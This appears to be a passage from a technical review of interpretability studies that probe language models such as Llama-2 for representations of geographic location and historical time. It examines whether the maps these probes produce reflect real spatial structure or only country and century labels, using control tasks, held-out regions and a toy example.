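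Longitude is a loop, so no single straight axis can represent it fully. Feuerstein and colleagues split the world's best-known cities into three stretches and built an axis for each. The stretch from Tokyo east to Manhattan gave the best order, with a τ of 0.85, even though it crosses the line where longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees. From Manhattan to Budapest τ was 0.79, and from Budapest to Tokyo it was 0.45. They suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle. The evidence is thin because they embedded each city with its country, as in "Manhattan, United States", and a model that only orders countries could get much of the city order right.

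The method works best for dates close to the seeds and fails for dates beyond them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that it picks up changes in what people write about over a period, such as the pandemic in May 2020, and not a universal time axis. The order remained when they masked years, events and people's names, but they call this result preliminary.

### Is time evenly spaced?

A linear probe for the year assumes that a decade in the sixteenth century spans the same distance in the activations as a decade in the twenty-first. Modell's method supported this assumption in Llama-2-7B for songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) looked at a period of a thousand years and found signs of compression.

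They asked 12 models, from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, to rate how similar two years are on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairs covered every year from 1525 to 2524, or a million ratings per model. They converted the ratings into distances and compared them with three formulas. One is the difference between the logarithms of the two years. Another counts how many digits have to change to turn one year into the other. The third measures each year from a reference point, which Li and colleagues fixed at 2025:

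$$d_{ref}(i,j) = \big|\log|2025-i| - \log|2025-j|\big|$$

This version of the formula applies when both years are on the same side of 2025. If they are on opposite sides, the two logarithms are added. The formula puts 2005 and 2015 log(20/10) ≈ 0.69 apart, but 1525 and 1535 only log(500/490) ≈ 0.02 apart. The ten-year gap nearer the present is therefore about 34 times as large.

The reference formula fitted the ratings best for six of the 12 models, with an R² between 0.04 and 0.63. The plain logarithm fitted best for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and the digit count fitted best for two other Qwen2.5 models. For the two smallest Llama models, none of the formulas explained any of the variation in the ratings. The reference formula's R² was highest for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (0.63) and only 0.31 for the 72-billion-parameter one, although Li and colleagues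 conclude that larger models compress time around a subjective present. They also estimated the reference point from the ratings, and it fell between 2010 and 2024 for the five models with a fairly clear one.

The formula is also odd. It adds logarithms for years on opposite sides of 2025, which makes 2015 twice as far from 2035 as from 1925 and puts no distance between 2024 and 2026. A poor fit could therefore come from the formula even if the models do compress time.

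Li and colleagues then fitted linear probes to each layer of the ten open models, using the activation at the end of the question to predict the three distances. In the Qwen models, the plain logarithm was easiest to predict in early layers and the reference distance in later ones. In the larger Llama models, the reference distance became as easy to predict as the logarithm only near the last layers. These probes recover the result of comparing two years written out in digits, so they do not show how a model represents when Dante lived.

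The two findings can both be true. Over 70 recent years, a compressed scale may be close enough to a straight line for Modell's method to favour the plain year, although a scale that stretched sharply towards 2025 should have shown up in the results. Modell also used the names of works, whereas Li and colleagues used the years themselves. Neither study ran the natural test, which is to apply Modell's method to people who died over many centuries. Li and colleagues also found that three text embedding models crowd distant years together, which suggests that some of the compression comes from the training text.

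### Newer models

The newest models in the PLS studies and in Li and colleagues' probes are from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, both from 2024. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed the layers of the newer open models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B for location. They did so only after training the models further on descriptions of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, so the results do not show what the models had learned from ordinary text.

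Before this extra training, Chu and colleagues asked the models to describe a place from its coordinates. gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 did worse than a baseline that picked a description at random, and Gemma 4 did only slightly better. This is consistent with the low scores of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes inside New York City, although a model could have a good map of a city and still be unable to use coordinates.

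*GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models on matching coordinates with places. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the country right in 96.5% of cases, the province in 72.9% and the city in 23.0%. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. The models do much better on a coarse scale than a fine one, as the probes on Llama-2 did. But the benchmark measures answers, not activations, and a model may fail because it handles strings of digits badly.

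Sparse autoencoders could offer a check that doesn't depend on a researcher's labels. These networks learn to rebuild an activation from a small number of active features, without being told what the features should mean. A feature active only for medieval people or only for places in Scandinavia would be evidence that the model itself separates them from others. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026), the closest recent work on geography, applies the method to location encoders, which turn coordinates into lists of numbers and are not language models. Outside researchers cannot use probes or sparse autoencoders on the most capable commercial models, because the companies do not release the activations.

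## Could the probe be building the map from country and century labels?

The test places that Barenholtz scored come from only 273 countries and territories. A linear probe on Llama-2 has 4,096 to 8,192 weights per coordinate, more than enough to store a position for each country or territory.

Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection to their own maps. They expect Llama-2 to have a separate feature for membership in each country. Even if the model had no other geographic features, a probe could produce a good world map by assigning each feature the latitude and longitude of its country. The geography would then come from the researchers' coordinate labels.

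### Three countries and three marks

Suppose an activation had only three entries, one each for France, Kenya and Australia, and each entry were 1 for places in its country and 0 for all others. A probe is trained on two cities from each country and then predicts the position of a third city from each. Positions in the table are rounded to whole degrees, and southern latitudes are negative.

| City | Activation | True position | Predicted position |
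|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | (1, 0, 0) | 46, 5 | 48.5, 4 |
| Lille | (1, 0, 0) | 51, 3 | 48.5, 4 |
| Nairobi | (0, 1, 0) | −1, 37 | −2.5, 38.5 |
| Mombasa | (0, 1, 0) | −4, 40 | −2.5, 38.5 |
| Perth | (0, 0, 1) | −32, 116 | −33, 133.5 |
| Sydney | (0, 0, 1) | −34, 151 | −33, 133.5 |
| Marseille (new) | (1, 0, 0) | 43, 5 | 48.5, 4 |
| Kisumu (new) | (0, 1, 0) | 0, 35 | −2.5, 38.5 |
| Brisbane (new) | (0, 0, 1) | −27, 153 | −33, 133.5 |

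The probe's weight for each mark is the average position of that country's training cities. On the three new cities, R² is 0.97 for both latitude and longitude. But the only geographic information in the activations is which country each city belongs to. The marks are all equally far from each other, so they don't place Kenya between France and Australia. The probe would have fitted just as well if the French and Australian cities' positions had been swapped in the labels.

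The usual precautions against overfitting do little here. With a ridge penalty $\lambda$ and no intercept, the weight for country $c$ is

$$w_c = \frac{n_c}{n_c + \lambda}\,\bar{y}_c$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training places in the country and $\bar{y}_c$ is their average latitude. A penalty of 1 shrinks the weights in the toy case by a third, but a country with 500 training places would keep 99.8% of its average. Testing on new names doesn't help either, because the new names come from the same countries.

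The construction also works for dates. With one label per century, a probe would predict a year near 1350 for everyone who died in the fourteenth century. For Dante, who died in 1321, the error would be about 29 years.

Some older evidence suggests that models group places by country. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* measured the cosine similarity between the activations for pairs of cities. In the larger of two BERT models, the average was 0.77 for cities in the same country and 0.65 for cities in different countries. In GPT-2, the averages were 0.90 and 0.89. But cities in the same country are also closer together, so a model with a smooth map and no country labels would also show the gap seen in BERT.

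The paper also trained a small network to predict from two countries' activations whether they share a border. It was right for 81–87% of pairs, compared with about 50% when the labels were shuffled. Country labels that were all equally distant from one another would hold no information about borders, so this suggests some arrangement between countries. However, a network can learn a good deal from other pairs, for example that an island country has no land borders.

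### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and a probe that assigns each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

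A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The linear probe can therefore memorize less than the neural network, but still a substantial amount. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, its accuracy fell to 64.0% on the random tags and hardly changed on the real ones.

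A direct copy of this test would be of little use for places, because each name occurs only once in the data. If every name had a random position, the probe would have nothing to memorize and reuse on the test names. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* used a similar control, which shuffled the coordinates among cities, refitted the probe ten times, and compared the average errors. With a linear probe, the real error for cities was 36% lower than the control error in GPT-2 and 56% lower in the larger BERT model. Three country marks would also beat this control, because shuffling breaks the link between France and its latitude.

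A control for the country objection would assign each country a random point on the map and give every place in that country the same point. The probe's score would then show how well it can learn an arbitrary map from country identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design for a different question. Its probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed, which depends heavily on the activation's position in the reasoning. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the position's average label but removes any finer pattern. The equivalent for places would be to shuffle coordinates within each country. Gurnee and Tegmark's robustness checks do not include a control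 task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a high score on random labels is not always due to the probe, since the activations may already contain the information that the random task needs. In this control, a probe could easily fit a map with countries at random points because the activations identify the country. If the real map needed fewer directions than the random one, or could be fit under a heavier penalty, some of its arrangement would have to come from the activations.

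As another baseline, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran part of Gurnee and Tegmark's data through a small, untrained neural network. The network's input included each place's coordinates, halved and with a few degrees of noise added, and a ridge probe on its activations produced a rough but recognizable world map. The experiment shows that a linear probe can recover coordinates from a random mixture that contains them. Altmeyer and colleagues use it to argue that a readable map is not a sign of general intelligence. Llama-2 was given names, not coordinates, so the experiment does not explain how location information got into its activations.

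*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how well a probe could score from the spelling of names alone and uses this as a floor. For places in the world and the United States, spelling accounts for half to two thirds of the published R², and the probes recover 63–77% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. For historical figures, they recover 46% of the gap with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 58% with the 70-billion-parameter one, which implies a floor of about 0.60. The place probes therefore find substantial information beyond spelling. But that information could include a country label, so this result doesn't rule out a map built from such labels.

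### Probes with fewer weights

Gurnee and Tegmark responded to this concern by fitting probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. They kept only the top $k$ directions from PCA, which doesn't use the labels, and fitted the probe to those $k$ numbers. As $k$ grew, the rank correlation between predicted and true values rose much faster than R². They take this as evidence that space and time are among the top dozen or so directions, and that a probe needs its other weights mainly to convert the model's own coordinates into degrees and years. The first several directions separated types of entity, which they think is why a few directions were not enough.

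Hundreds of unrelated, equally common country labels would not produce this result, because their variance would be spread evenly over hundreds of directions, and no dozen of those directions would put the countries in order. But labels for large regions could. If places were spread evenly from north to south, and the activations encoded only which half each place is in, a probe could reach a rank correlation of 0.87 and an R² of 0.75 without ordering the places within either half.

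Part of the gap between rank correlation and R² is also arithmetic. For a well-calibrated linear probe, R² is roughly the square of the correlation between predictions and true values, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an R² of 0.25, and 0.8 to 0.64. The rank correlation will usually be higher than R² at small $k$, whether or not the model has coordinates that need converting.

When Barenholtz kept only 300 principal components of Llama-2-7B, R² barely fell. It went from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude, from 0.88 to 0.87 for longitude, and from 0.78 to 0.76 for year of death. A good map evidently doesn't need thousands of weights, but 300 are still enough for one per country. Heinzerling and Inui found that two to six PLS components suffice, but this doesn't answer the objection either, because PLS uses the labels to choose its directions. In the toy case, its first component would weight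 each mark by how far its country's average latitude lies from the overall average, and that component alone would reproduce every predicted latitude.

### Testing on a new type of place

Gurnee and Tegmark also considered whether a probe might add up separate directions for different kinds of entity, such as one for the latitude of cities and another for the latitude of lakes. They trained probes on every type but one and tested them on the missing type, leaving out only types that make up less than half of a dataset. Populated places and songs were therefore never left out. The table gives the average proximity error, for which 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

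| Dataset | 7B, type in training | 7B, type absent | 70B, type in training | 70B, type absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.120 | 0.151 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.313 | 0.367 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.224 | 0.305 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| News headlines | 0.199 | 0.289 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

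The directions the probes use are largely shared between entity types. If cities and lakes had unrelated directions, a probe trained without lakes would not learn to use the lake direction, and its error on lakes would be close to 0.5. The actual errors are far lower. For world places on the 70B model, leaving out a type raises the error by only 0.034, and for historical figures it makes no difference.

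The exception is songs, films and books, where the error on the 70B model rises from 0.159 to 0.271. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the rank correlation stays high. The three types are spread differently over the decades, so a probe can put the works in the right order and still date the whole of a type it wasn't trained on too early or too late.

This test does not address the objection that the probe could be using country labels. Lake Naivasha is in Kenya, so in the toy case it would have the same mark as Nairobi. A probe trained on cities would put the lake at the average position of Kenyan cities, which is a good guess at its location.

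### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the natural form of the representation is a hierarchical mesh, a set of reference points at several scales. They do not claim that the models store latitude and longitude as such. The activation for a place would combine the nearest points at each scale, with larger weights for closer ones. The activation for Lyon might combine a point for Europe, a point for France and, at the finest scale, points for Marseille, Geneva and Paris. A mixture of 40% Marseille (43, 5), 40% Geneva (46, 6) and 20% Paris (49, 2) gives a latitude of 45.4 and a longitude of 4.8, close to Lyon's 46 and 5. Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to have more points and finer scales, down to neighbourhoods in cities, and suggest using sparse autoencoders to find them.

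Unlike country marks, the mesh has graded weights, so it can place Lyon between other cities, and its points need not follow borders. But it has the same weakness as the toy case, because a probe could still learn the position of each reference point from its training labels. A mesh is a map in a stronger sense only if the activations for its points are themselves arranged like the points on the globe.

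Modell's results for Llama-2-7B fit the conjecture. After a rotation that makes each function close to zero for most entries, the most predictable functions of release date separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, much as the functions of location pick out single states. But yes-or-no features for states and decades could produce the same pattern, and the rotation is designed to favour localized functions.

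### How much of the score is the right country or century?

Barenholtz measured how accurately country and century labels alone predict locations and dates. His group-mean predictor is told the true country of each test place and predicts the average position of that country's training places. For historical figures, it is told the true century of death and predicts the average year. Barenholtz also computed within-group correlations by subtracting each group's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlating the remainders. The group-mean predictor scores 0 on this measure because it predicts the same value for every member of a group.

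| Predictor | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | R², year of death | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Group-mean predictor | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The group-mean predictor has a higher R² than the probes in every case, although it predicts the same location for Marseille and Lille and the same year for 1301 and 1399. Differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude, and differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in year of death. R² on these datasets therefore depends almost entirely on getting the country or century roughly right. Even placing every location perfectly within its country could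 add no more than 0.04 to R².

The results for the order of places within continents are similar. For latitude, the correlation rises from 0.36 at layer 0 to 0.80 at layer 24 of Llama-2-7B, but the group-mean predictor reaches 0.92. Barenholtz concludes that the layers mostly add information about the correct country or century.

He also replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for all the test places in its true country. This discards any order the probe had found within the country, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Averaging by century in the same way raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. Much of the probe's error is therefore scatter around group averages that are roughly correct.

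Low within-group correlations do not prove that the activations hold only labels. A smooth but blurred map would have them too, because random errors matter more when the true distances are small. Suppose a probe read such a map and its errors were unrelated to the true positions. If $w$ is the share of variance inside groups, the correlation within groups would be about

$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{w}{w + 1 - R^2}}$$

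For year of death, $w$ is 0.004 and R² is 0.78, which gives a correlation of 0.13, close to the measured 0.12. A timeline with no century boundaries, blurred by about two hundred years, would therefore do about as badly within centuries as Llama-2-7B does. For places, the formula gives 0.50 for latitude and 0.45 for longitude, well above the measured 0.35 and 0.23. The probe's map is worse within countries than its overall accuracy suggests, which is some evidence for country-like marks. The calculation is rough because real errors vary by region, but it suggests that the objection is stronger for places than for dates.

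### Removing country membership from the activations

In his other experiment, Barenholtz tested directly whether the activations contain anything besides the labels. For each place, he predicted the activation from its country alone, which gives roughly the average activation for that country, and subtracted the prediction. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations for places. For historical figures, he did the same with centuries and removed less than 4%. He then fitted new probes to what was left.

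In both Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, R² fell to at most 0.01 for latitude, longitude and year of death. This drop does not prove that the maps consisted of country labels, because it would also occur with a genuine map. If one entry of the activation were exactly the latitude, subtracting the country averages would leave only each place's distance north or south of its country's average. The information that France is north of Kenya would be lost, and R² could not exceed about 0.04.

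The within-country correlations are more informative. With three pure country marks, the subtraction would leave only zeros, and a new probe could not order places. The new probe reached correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2-7B, and 0.47 and 0.49 in Pythia-2.8B, all higher than before the removal. The original probe could reduce its error most by getting countries right, so its weights were fitted to do that. With the differences between countries gone, the new probe could reduce its error only by ordering places within them.

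The tiny R² is consistent with these correlations. Variance within countries is 4% of the total, and a correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of that, or roughly 0.01 of the total variance.

The simplest version of the objection therefore fails for places. The activations carry information about position inside a country, and the original probe made poor use of it. It is unclear how fine this information is. Barenholtz pools all countries, and large ones contribute most because their places lie furthest from the average, so a model that separated only the eastern and western halves of the United States, Canada and Russia could score fairly well. Static word embeddings also carry some of the order, since removing the part they share with the activations as well lowered the Llama-2-7B correlations to 0.46 and 0.39.

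For historical figures, the removal only raised the correlation within centuries from 0.12 to 0.13, so the original probe had not been obscuring a finer order. The activations may encode the century and almost nothing about dates within it, or they may encode a timeline too imprecise to separate people who died a few decades apart.

The objection also applies to finer labels. If activations encode the state or province, a probe can give each one its own position within the country, and the order of places inside Germany would then come from labels for Bavaria and Saxony. Llama-2's activations have enough entries for thousands of such labels, and Gurnee and Tegmark concede that their tests might not rule out a hierarchy of yes-or-no features. A probe can learn the position of Bavaria or France only if its training data include places there, so Gurnee and Tegmark also left whole countries and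 periods out of training.

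## Do the probes work for regions and periods left out of their training?

A random split puts some French towns in the training data and others in the test data, so a probe can score well on Marseille because it has learned where Lyon and Lille are. Spatial statisticians know this problem well. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) describes it for a model that scores small areas called tracts. A randomly withheld tract usually has training tracts all around it, so the model can do well on the test by relying on the neighbours. *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* (2024) cites several studies in which an ordinary test set underestimated the error because it resembled the training data more than the data the model would be used on.

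The usual way to keep test points away from their neighbours in the training data is to leave out a whole region or period, train on the rest, test on the missing part, and repeat this for every block. Some neighbours remain, though. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) notes that points near the edge of a block are much closer to the training data than points in its centre. If France is left out, Strasbourg still has German towns just across the Rhine in the training data.

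### Leaving out countries, states and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark left one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time out of the probes' training data, depending on the dataset. The table shows the average proximity error of the probes on Llama-2-70B, where an error of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The third column shows the error on test entries from those same places and periods under the ordinary random split.

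| Dataset | Block left out | Error, block in training | Error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving a region or period out of a probe's training raises the error far more for places than for dates. The error more than doubles for world places but rises by only 0.004 for historical figures.

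The probes' error on countries left out of their training did not fall steadily with model size. It was 0.170 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.156 for the 13-billion and 0.164 for the 70-billion. For New York, the error for the smallest model was 0.473, only slightly better than chance.

Chance is a lenient standard, because a probe can score better than the chance level of 0.5 by always guessing the average. Suppose dates are evenly spaced over a period and all other predictions are accurate. If the probe always guesses the middle date, half of the other predictions are closer for someone who died at the very start of the period, and none are closer for someone who died in the middle. The average over everyone is 0.375. For places spread evenly over a disc, always guessing the centre gives about 0.29. The probes clearly do better than these figures on held-out countries and centuries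 but not on held-out boroughs, although the comparison is rougher for New York because the other predictions there are inaccurate too.

### Right direction, wrong position

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the predictions for each held-out country and state. The probes placed them in the right direction from the average training place, but not in the right position. For example, if that average were in southern Europe, the predictions for a held-out Kenya would lie to the south-east, but not in Kenya.

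Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model itself has features for position, and that the probe memorizes only the conversion from the model's coordinates to degrees. They concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce the same pattern.

The toy case of three country marks shows how this could happen. Suppose the probe trains only on the French and Kenyan cities, with a very small penalty and an intercept. The mark for Australia is 0 for every training city, so its weight stays at 0. The probe then places both Perth and Sydney at the average location of the training cities, 23° north and 21° east, which is in Libya.

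A fourth mark could show whether a place is in the Commonwealth, which includes Kenya and Australia but not France. The penalty would split the difference between Kenya and France among the marks, giving the Commonwealth mark a weight of −17 for latitude and +11.5 for longitude. The prediction for the Australian cities would then move to 14.5° north and 27° east, in Sudan. Like Australia, this point is south-east of the training average, but it is thousands of kilometres from Australia. A probe can therefore get the rough direction right from a single shared yes-or-no feature, even though the activations contain no map.

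### Leaving out continents

Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving a whole continent out of the training data at a time. He decided in advance to use layer 19 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, because choosing the best layer on Gurnee and Tegmark's training data would have used information from every continent, including the one left out. The table gives the median error for places on each continent when the probe had no training data from that continent.

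| Continent left out | Places | Latitude error | Longitude error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,406 | 19.5° | 16.9° |
| Americas | 9,953 | 26.6° | 152.5° |
| Asia | 7,104 | 6.5° | 70.3° |
| Europe | 9,614 | 34.4° | 23.6° |
| Oceania | 3,526 | 54.4° | 147.8° |
| Random split | all | 3° | 8° |

An error of 152.5° would move Chicago to about the longitude of Karachi. Places within one continent span too small a range for R² to be informative, so Barenholtz computed a single R² over the predictions for all five continents. It was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both under a random split. Pythia-2.8B did worse, at −0.31 and −0.74.

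A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than guessing the average of all the places every time, but that average includes the block left out of the probe's training. With five blocks of equal size, the average of the four training blocks lies on the opposite side of the overall average from the missing block. A probe that always guessed the training average would be off from the missing block's average by 1.25 times that block's distance from the overall average. Squaring 1.25 gives 1.56, so the probe's R² could be as low as −0.56, or lower with unequal blocks. The longitude score is therefore about what a probe with no information on the missing continent might get, and the latitude score may be slightly better.

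Longitude errors are largest for the Americas and Oceania, at the two ends of the scale, and smallest for Africa and Europe, in the middle. This pattern would also appear if the probe predicted longitudes near the training average, since the middle continents are never far from it. However, Asia lies between continents that were in the training data, and the probe's longitude error there was still 70°.

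The probes on static vectors also failed. With averaged word embeddings, R² ranged from −0.40 to −0.52 for latitude and from −0.89 to −0.94 for longitude. Static entity vectors, each of which represents an already identified place, scored −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. Llama-2 has a large advantage over word embeddings under a random split, but both predict locations poorly in regions left out of training.

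### Dates inside and outside the training range

For historical figures, Barenholtz divided death years into five nearly equal blocks and left out one at a time. Predicting a middle block is interpolation, because the training data include earlier and later deaths, while predicting the first or last block is extrapolation beyond the training dates. The table gives the median error in years, with GloVe as an example of static word embeddings.

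| Period left out | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151–1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386–1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600–1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815–2021 | 398 | 328 | 337 |
| Random split | 174 | 139 | 101 |

The Llama-2 probe's errors on the three middle held-out periods are 97 to 133 years, about the same as under a random split. Its errors on the two outer periods are several times larger. Over all five periods, R² is 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, compared with 0.78 and 0.68 under a random split. R² is negative for all the static vectors.

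Some of the middle blocks are weaker evidence of interpolation than others. The block from 1386 to 1599 is only 213 years wide, so if the deaths are evenly spread, guessing the same year inside it for every death would give a median error of at most about 107 years. The average training date probably falls inside this block, so the probe's error of 108 years there is unimpressive.

The result for 1600–1814 is much more informative. If the deaths are evenly spread within the later blocks, the average training date must be before 1460, at least 250 years earlier than the typical death in this block. The probe missed by only 97 years, so it used information in the activations that places these people between those who died earlier and those who died later.

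The probes extrapolate badly. An error of 337 years would move Charles Darwin's death from 1882 to 1545. Dating everyone in the last block to 1814, the latest year in the training data, would have given an error of about 100 years, but the probe placed most of these people well inside the period it had trained on. An error of 509 years would move Charlemagne's death from 814 to 1323.

Even so, the probe did better than always guessing the average training date, which would be off by more than 500 years for the last block. Its predictions moved in the right direction but not far enough, much like Gurnee and Tegmark's result for countries.

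### Why the two studies look so different

Gurnee and Tegmark hold out much smaller blocks. A probe trained without Kenya can still learn from Uganda and Tanzania, whose activations probably resemble Kenya's, but one trained without any of Africa has no such neighbours to learn from. Their historical figures span about thirty centuries, so only two of the blocks lie at the ends of the range, compared with two out of five in Barenholtz's test. The averages in their table therefore mostly measure interpolation.

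Proximity error and R² also treat large errors differently. Proximity error is the fraction of other predictions that are closer to the true value, so it can be low even for a large error where the data are sparse. Suppose someone died in 500 BC and a probe put the death in AD 1100, an error of 1,600 years. Fewer than a fifth of the figures died before 1150, so the proximity error would be below 0.2 if the other predictions were roughly right. R² uses squared errors, so this error would count as one of the worst in the dataset.

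The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A country or century left out of training seems to lie near its neighbours in the activations, but a single linear rule doesn't extend to a left-out continent or to dates beyond the training range. Neither study reports the other's measure on its own held-out blocks, which would test this directly.

The largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, and he notes that larger models might generalize better to continents left out of the probe's training. Gurnee and Tegmark's results give little support for this when countries are left out instead, since the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 13-billion one.

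### What a failure can show

If a probe could locate places on a continent left out of its training, that would be strong evidence that the model does more than mark which country each place is in, because a probe cannot learn the position of a country mark that was absent from its training. A failure is much harder to interpret, because several quite different representations would produce it.

The ridge penalty is one reason probes do poorly on regions left out of training. When Oceania is missing from the training data, the activations hardly vary along a direction that separates it from the other continents. The penalty therefore keeps the probe's weight on that direction close to zero, and predictions for places in Oceania fall back towards the training average. This would happen even if the model used the direction as part of a well-ordered map.

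Longitude poses a separate problem because it jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific. Pythia's median error for Oceania was 181°, although no two places can be more than 180° apart in longitude. The scores must therefore treat longitude as a line, so a prediction of 179° for a place at −179° counts as an error of 358° instead of 2°. If a model arranged longitudes in a loop, a probe trained only on the other continents could also misread the position of the Americas, even if the model had it right.

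A curved code for time would have a similar effect. If the activations arranged the years along a curve, a straight line fitted to the middle of the curve would work for a missing period within that stretch and fail beyond it. This matches the results for historical figures, but overlapping yes-or-no features for eras would match them too. Figures from the seventeenth century would share some of these features with figures from the sixteenth and some with figures from the nineteenth, whereas figures from the last block would have many features absent from the probe's training data.

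An experiment in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) also suggests caution. Park trained transformers on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two of them. The models saw only code names for the cities and the answers, never coordinates. The model trained on all seven tasks developed a recognizable world map, visible in its main directions of variation without any labels.

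Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and trained this model further on one task at a time with the new cities included. After training on distances, it could use the new cities only for distances. After training on angles, it could also use them for the other tasks to a significant degree. Training on some tasks made it harder for the model to add the new cities to its map. A model can therefore have a good map and still represent one region separately from it. Llama-2 is only loosely comparable, because it learned about Africa together with the rest of the world, not later.

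### Models trained on locations

Chu and colleagues tested whether models can learn to generalize across space if they receive locations directly. They gave the three open models extra training on Airbnb listings from Los Angeles and London. In one version, the models got each listing's coordinates as text. In another, they got 144 numbers computed from the coordinates and designed to be similar for nearby places.

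Probe errors were lower for all the tuned models than for the untuned ones. But this is weak evidence that the probes work for unseen places, because Chu and colleagues randomly split the locations used for tuning into training and test data for the probe. Each listing also yields several descriptions, so descriptions of the same flat could end up in both sets. The tuned models had already seen these descriptions with their locations, so the lower error may be partly due to memorization. The probe was also a small neural network, so the result doesn't show that a linear probe could read the location more easily after tuning.

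To test unseen places, they used the models' answers instead. Before tuning, they divided each city into a grid, with cells about 500 m wide in Los Angeles and just over 1 km wide in London, and withheld a random 20% of the cells. They then asked the tuned models to describe places in those cells and scored how close the answers were in meaning to the real descriptions, with 1 as the best score.

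| Method | Los Angeles | London |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from the four nearest training locations | 0.521 | 0.531 |
| Coordinates as text, three models | 0.533–0.542 | 0.552–0.560 |
| Coordinates as a list of numbers, three models | 0.543–0.552 | 0.561–0.562 |

The tuned models did better than copying from the neighbours, but even the better version, which used the list of numbers instead of text, gained only 0.02 to 0.03. Copying became noticeably worse once the nearest training location was more than 200 m away, while the models' scores fell more slowly. This is evidence that the models interpolate over short gaps within a city they were tuned on, which is far easier than placing a continent left out of training.

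Chu and colleagues also asked the Gemma models for the distance to Los Angeles airport from seven places in withheld areas. For a place 1.3 miles away, the version with the list of numbers answered 2.5 miles, and the version with text coordinates answered 15. But over all seven places, the version with the list of numbers was off by 5.6 miles on average, compared with 6.5 for the untuned model. A version given only the number of a grid cell was off by 4.7 miles on average, although it gave nearly the same answer every time, between 10.5 and 14 miles.

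## How much of the signal is already in which words occur together?

When Barenholtz held out whole continents, probes on static word embeddings failed in much the same way as probes on Llama-2. One explanation is that both use the same information. A word embedding reflects only which words occur near each other, but those patterns depend on place and time. Towns in one region share a language, a currency, a climate and neighbours, so writers use similar words around their names. People who lived at the same time share wars, rulers and fashions. A probe could use this vocabulary to place names found near "fjord" and "krone" in Scandinavia, and names found near "telegraph" in the nineteenth century.

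Barenholtz uses this to object to Gurnee and Tegmark's conclusion that language models learn more coherent representations of the real world, rather than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics." The information their probes use may be only memorized associations between a name and other words. If a fixed table of word statistics supports the same probes, accuracy alone does not show which of the two the models learn.

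### Maps from newspaper text

Researchers drew maps from word statistics long before anyone probed Llama-2. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They used 50 large US cities and samples of three to five million words each from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* of the mid-1990s.

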